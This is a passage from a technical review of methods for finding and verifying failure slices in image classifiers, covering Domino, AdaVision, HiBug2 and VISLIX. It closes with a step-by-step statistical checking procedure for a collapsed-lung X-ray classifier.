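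Gao and colleagues compared Domino with AdaVision, a tool in which a person types a description and marks some of the retrieved images as passes or failures. The tool then retrieves more images similar to the failures, and the person refines the description. Since this steers the search toward failures, the error rate during the search is biased upward, like the error rate of a slice. They therefore left every image the person had already seen out of the comparison. They tested two models, the large vision transformer ViT-H/14 and the older ResNet-50.

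| Description of the images | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Object name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's captions led to harder images than the object's name alone, but the failure rates were far below those of a typical slice. One coherent caption described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new images that fitted it. About 62% of the template captions and a third of the others were not tested because they were nonsensical or did not mention the object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

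The comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage because it had only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class to search. ViT-H/14 was right on about 90% of the bananas and brooms, leaving around five mistakes in each class, too few for any clustering method to find five reliable patterns. AdaVision could draw on billions of images and a person's judgment. People developed its descriptions using only ViT-H/14, but the images they described were also difficult for ResNet-50.

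In a separate study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain search by description. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct kinds of failure with AdaVision, compared with one of the 40 using the plain search.

Gao and colleagues also tested a repair by fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on 600 images that matched the 30 AdaVision descriptions. Accuracy on new images of these kinds rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary photographs of the objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on the descriptions. The researchers also checked whether the repair had reduced accuracy on related images. For example, the classifier had mistaken bananas on kitchen counters for microwaves, so they tested it on real microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on 19 such groups did not fall.

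### Recent studies with practitioners

Studies from 2025 have included professional vision developers, but they provide little evidence about whether the participants' conclusions were correct. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared the tool with its predecessor. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, but nobody tested the failures they found on new images.

In *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), six experts in driver-assistance systems used an interactive tool to explore the errors of object detectors. They praised the tool and rated it well. One expert suspected that a car detector had trouble with snow, searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the results looked right. The tool reported that the detector had found 27% of the cars in this group, which works out to three of 11, compared with 78% of all cars.

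So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but selection could account for much of it. The tool searches descriptions of the detector's mistakes, then adds correct detections only if they lie close to those mistakes in feature space, so it can leave out snowy scenes in which the detector found every car. The expert also set the boundary of the group while looking at the results. A fair test would be to collect new photographs of cars in snow and count how many of the cars the detector finds.

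### A checking procedure

For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, a developer could combine these precautions as follows.

1. Before the search, reserve part of the labeled X-rays for testing. Keep all the images of one patient on the same side of the split, because they resemble each other. Web collections such as LAION-5B are poor substitutes for medical images.

2. Search the remaining X-rays and show each slice to several people separately, including a radiologist. Show them correctly classified images of the same class as well. Keep every distinct description, not just the most popular one.

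3. Turn each description into a rule that someone else can apply. "No chest drain" might become "no part of a drain is visible anywhere in the image". Settle unclear cases, such as a drain that is barely visible at the edge, before looking at any results.

4. Write down how many descriptions there are to test and how large a gap in accuracy would matter.

5. Have people apply the rule to a random sample of the reserved X-rays with collapsed lungs, without seeing the classifier's predictions. If the subclass makes up 5% of the class, finding 50 examples means looking through about 1,000 images. Ranking the images with CLIP or a medical equivalent would save time, but it could favor the clearest examples and hide the failure.

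6. Compare accuracy on the matching images with accuracy on the rest of the class, and correct for the number of descriptions. If the classifier is right on 90% of the class and the developer tests five descriptions with 50 images each, the Bonferroni correction requires 11 errors. This would detect a subclass with 70% accuracy about 92% of the time, but one with 80% accuracy only 42% of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a smaller gap does not exist.

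7. If the failure is real, test its possible causes by changing the images or the training. After a repair, measure accuracy again on X-rays that played no part in the earlier steps, and include patients with drains and healthy patients to make sure that the repair has not moved the errors to them.
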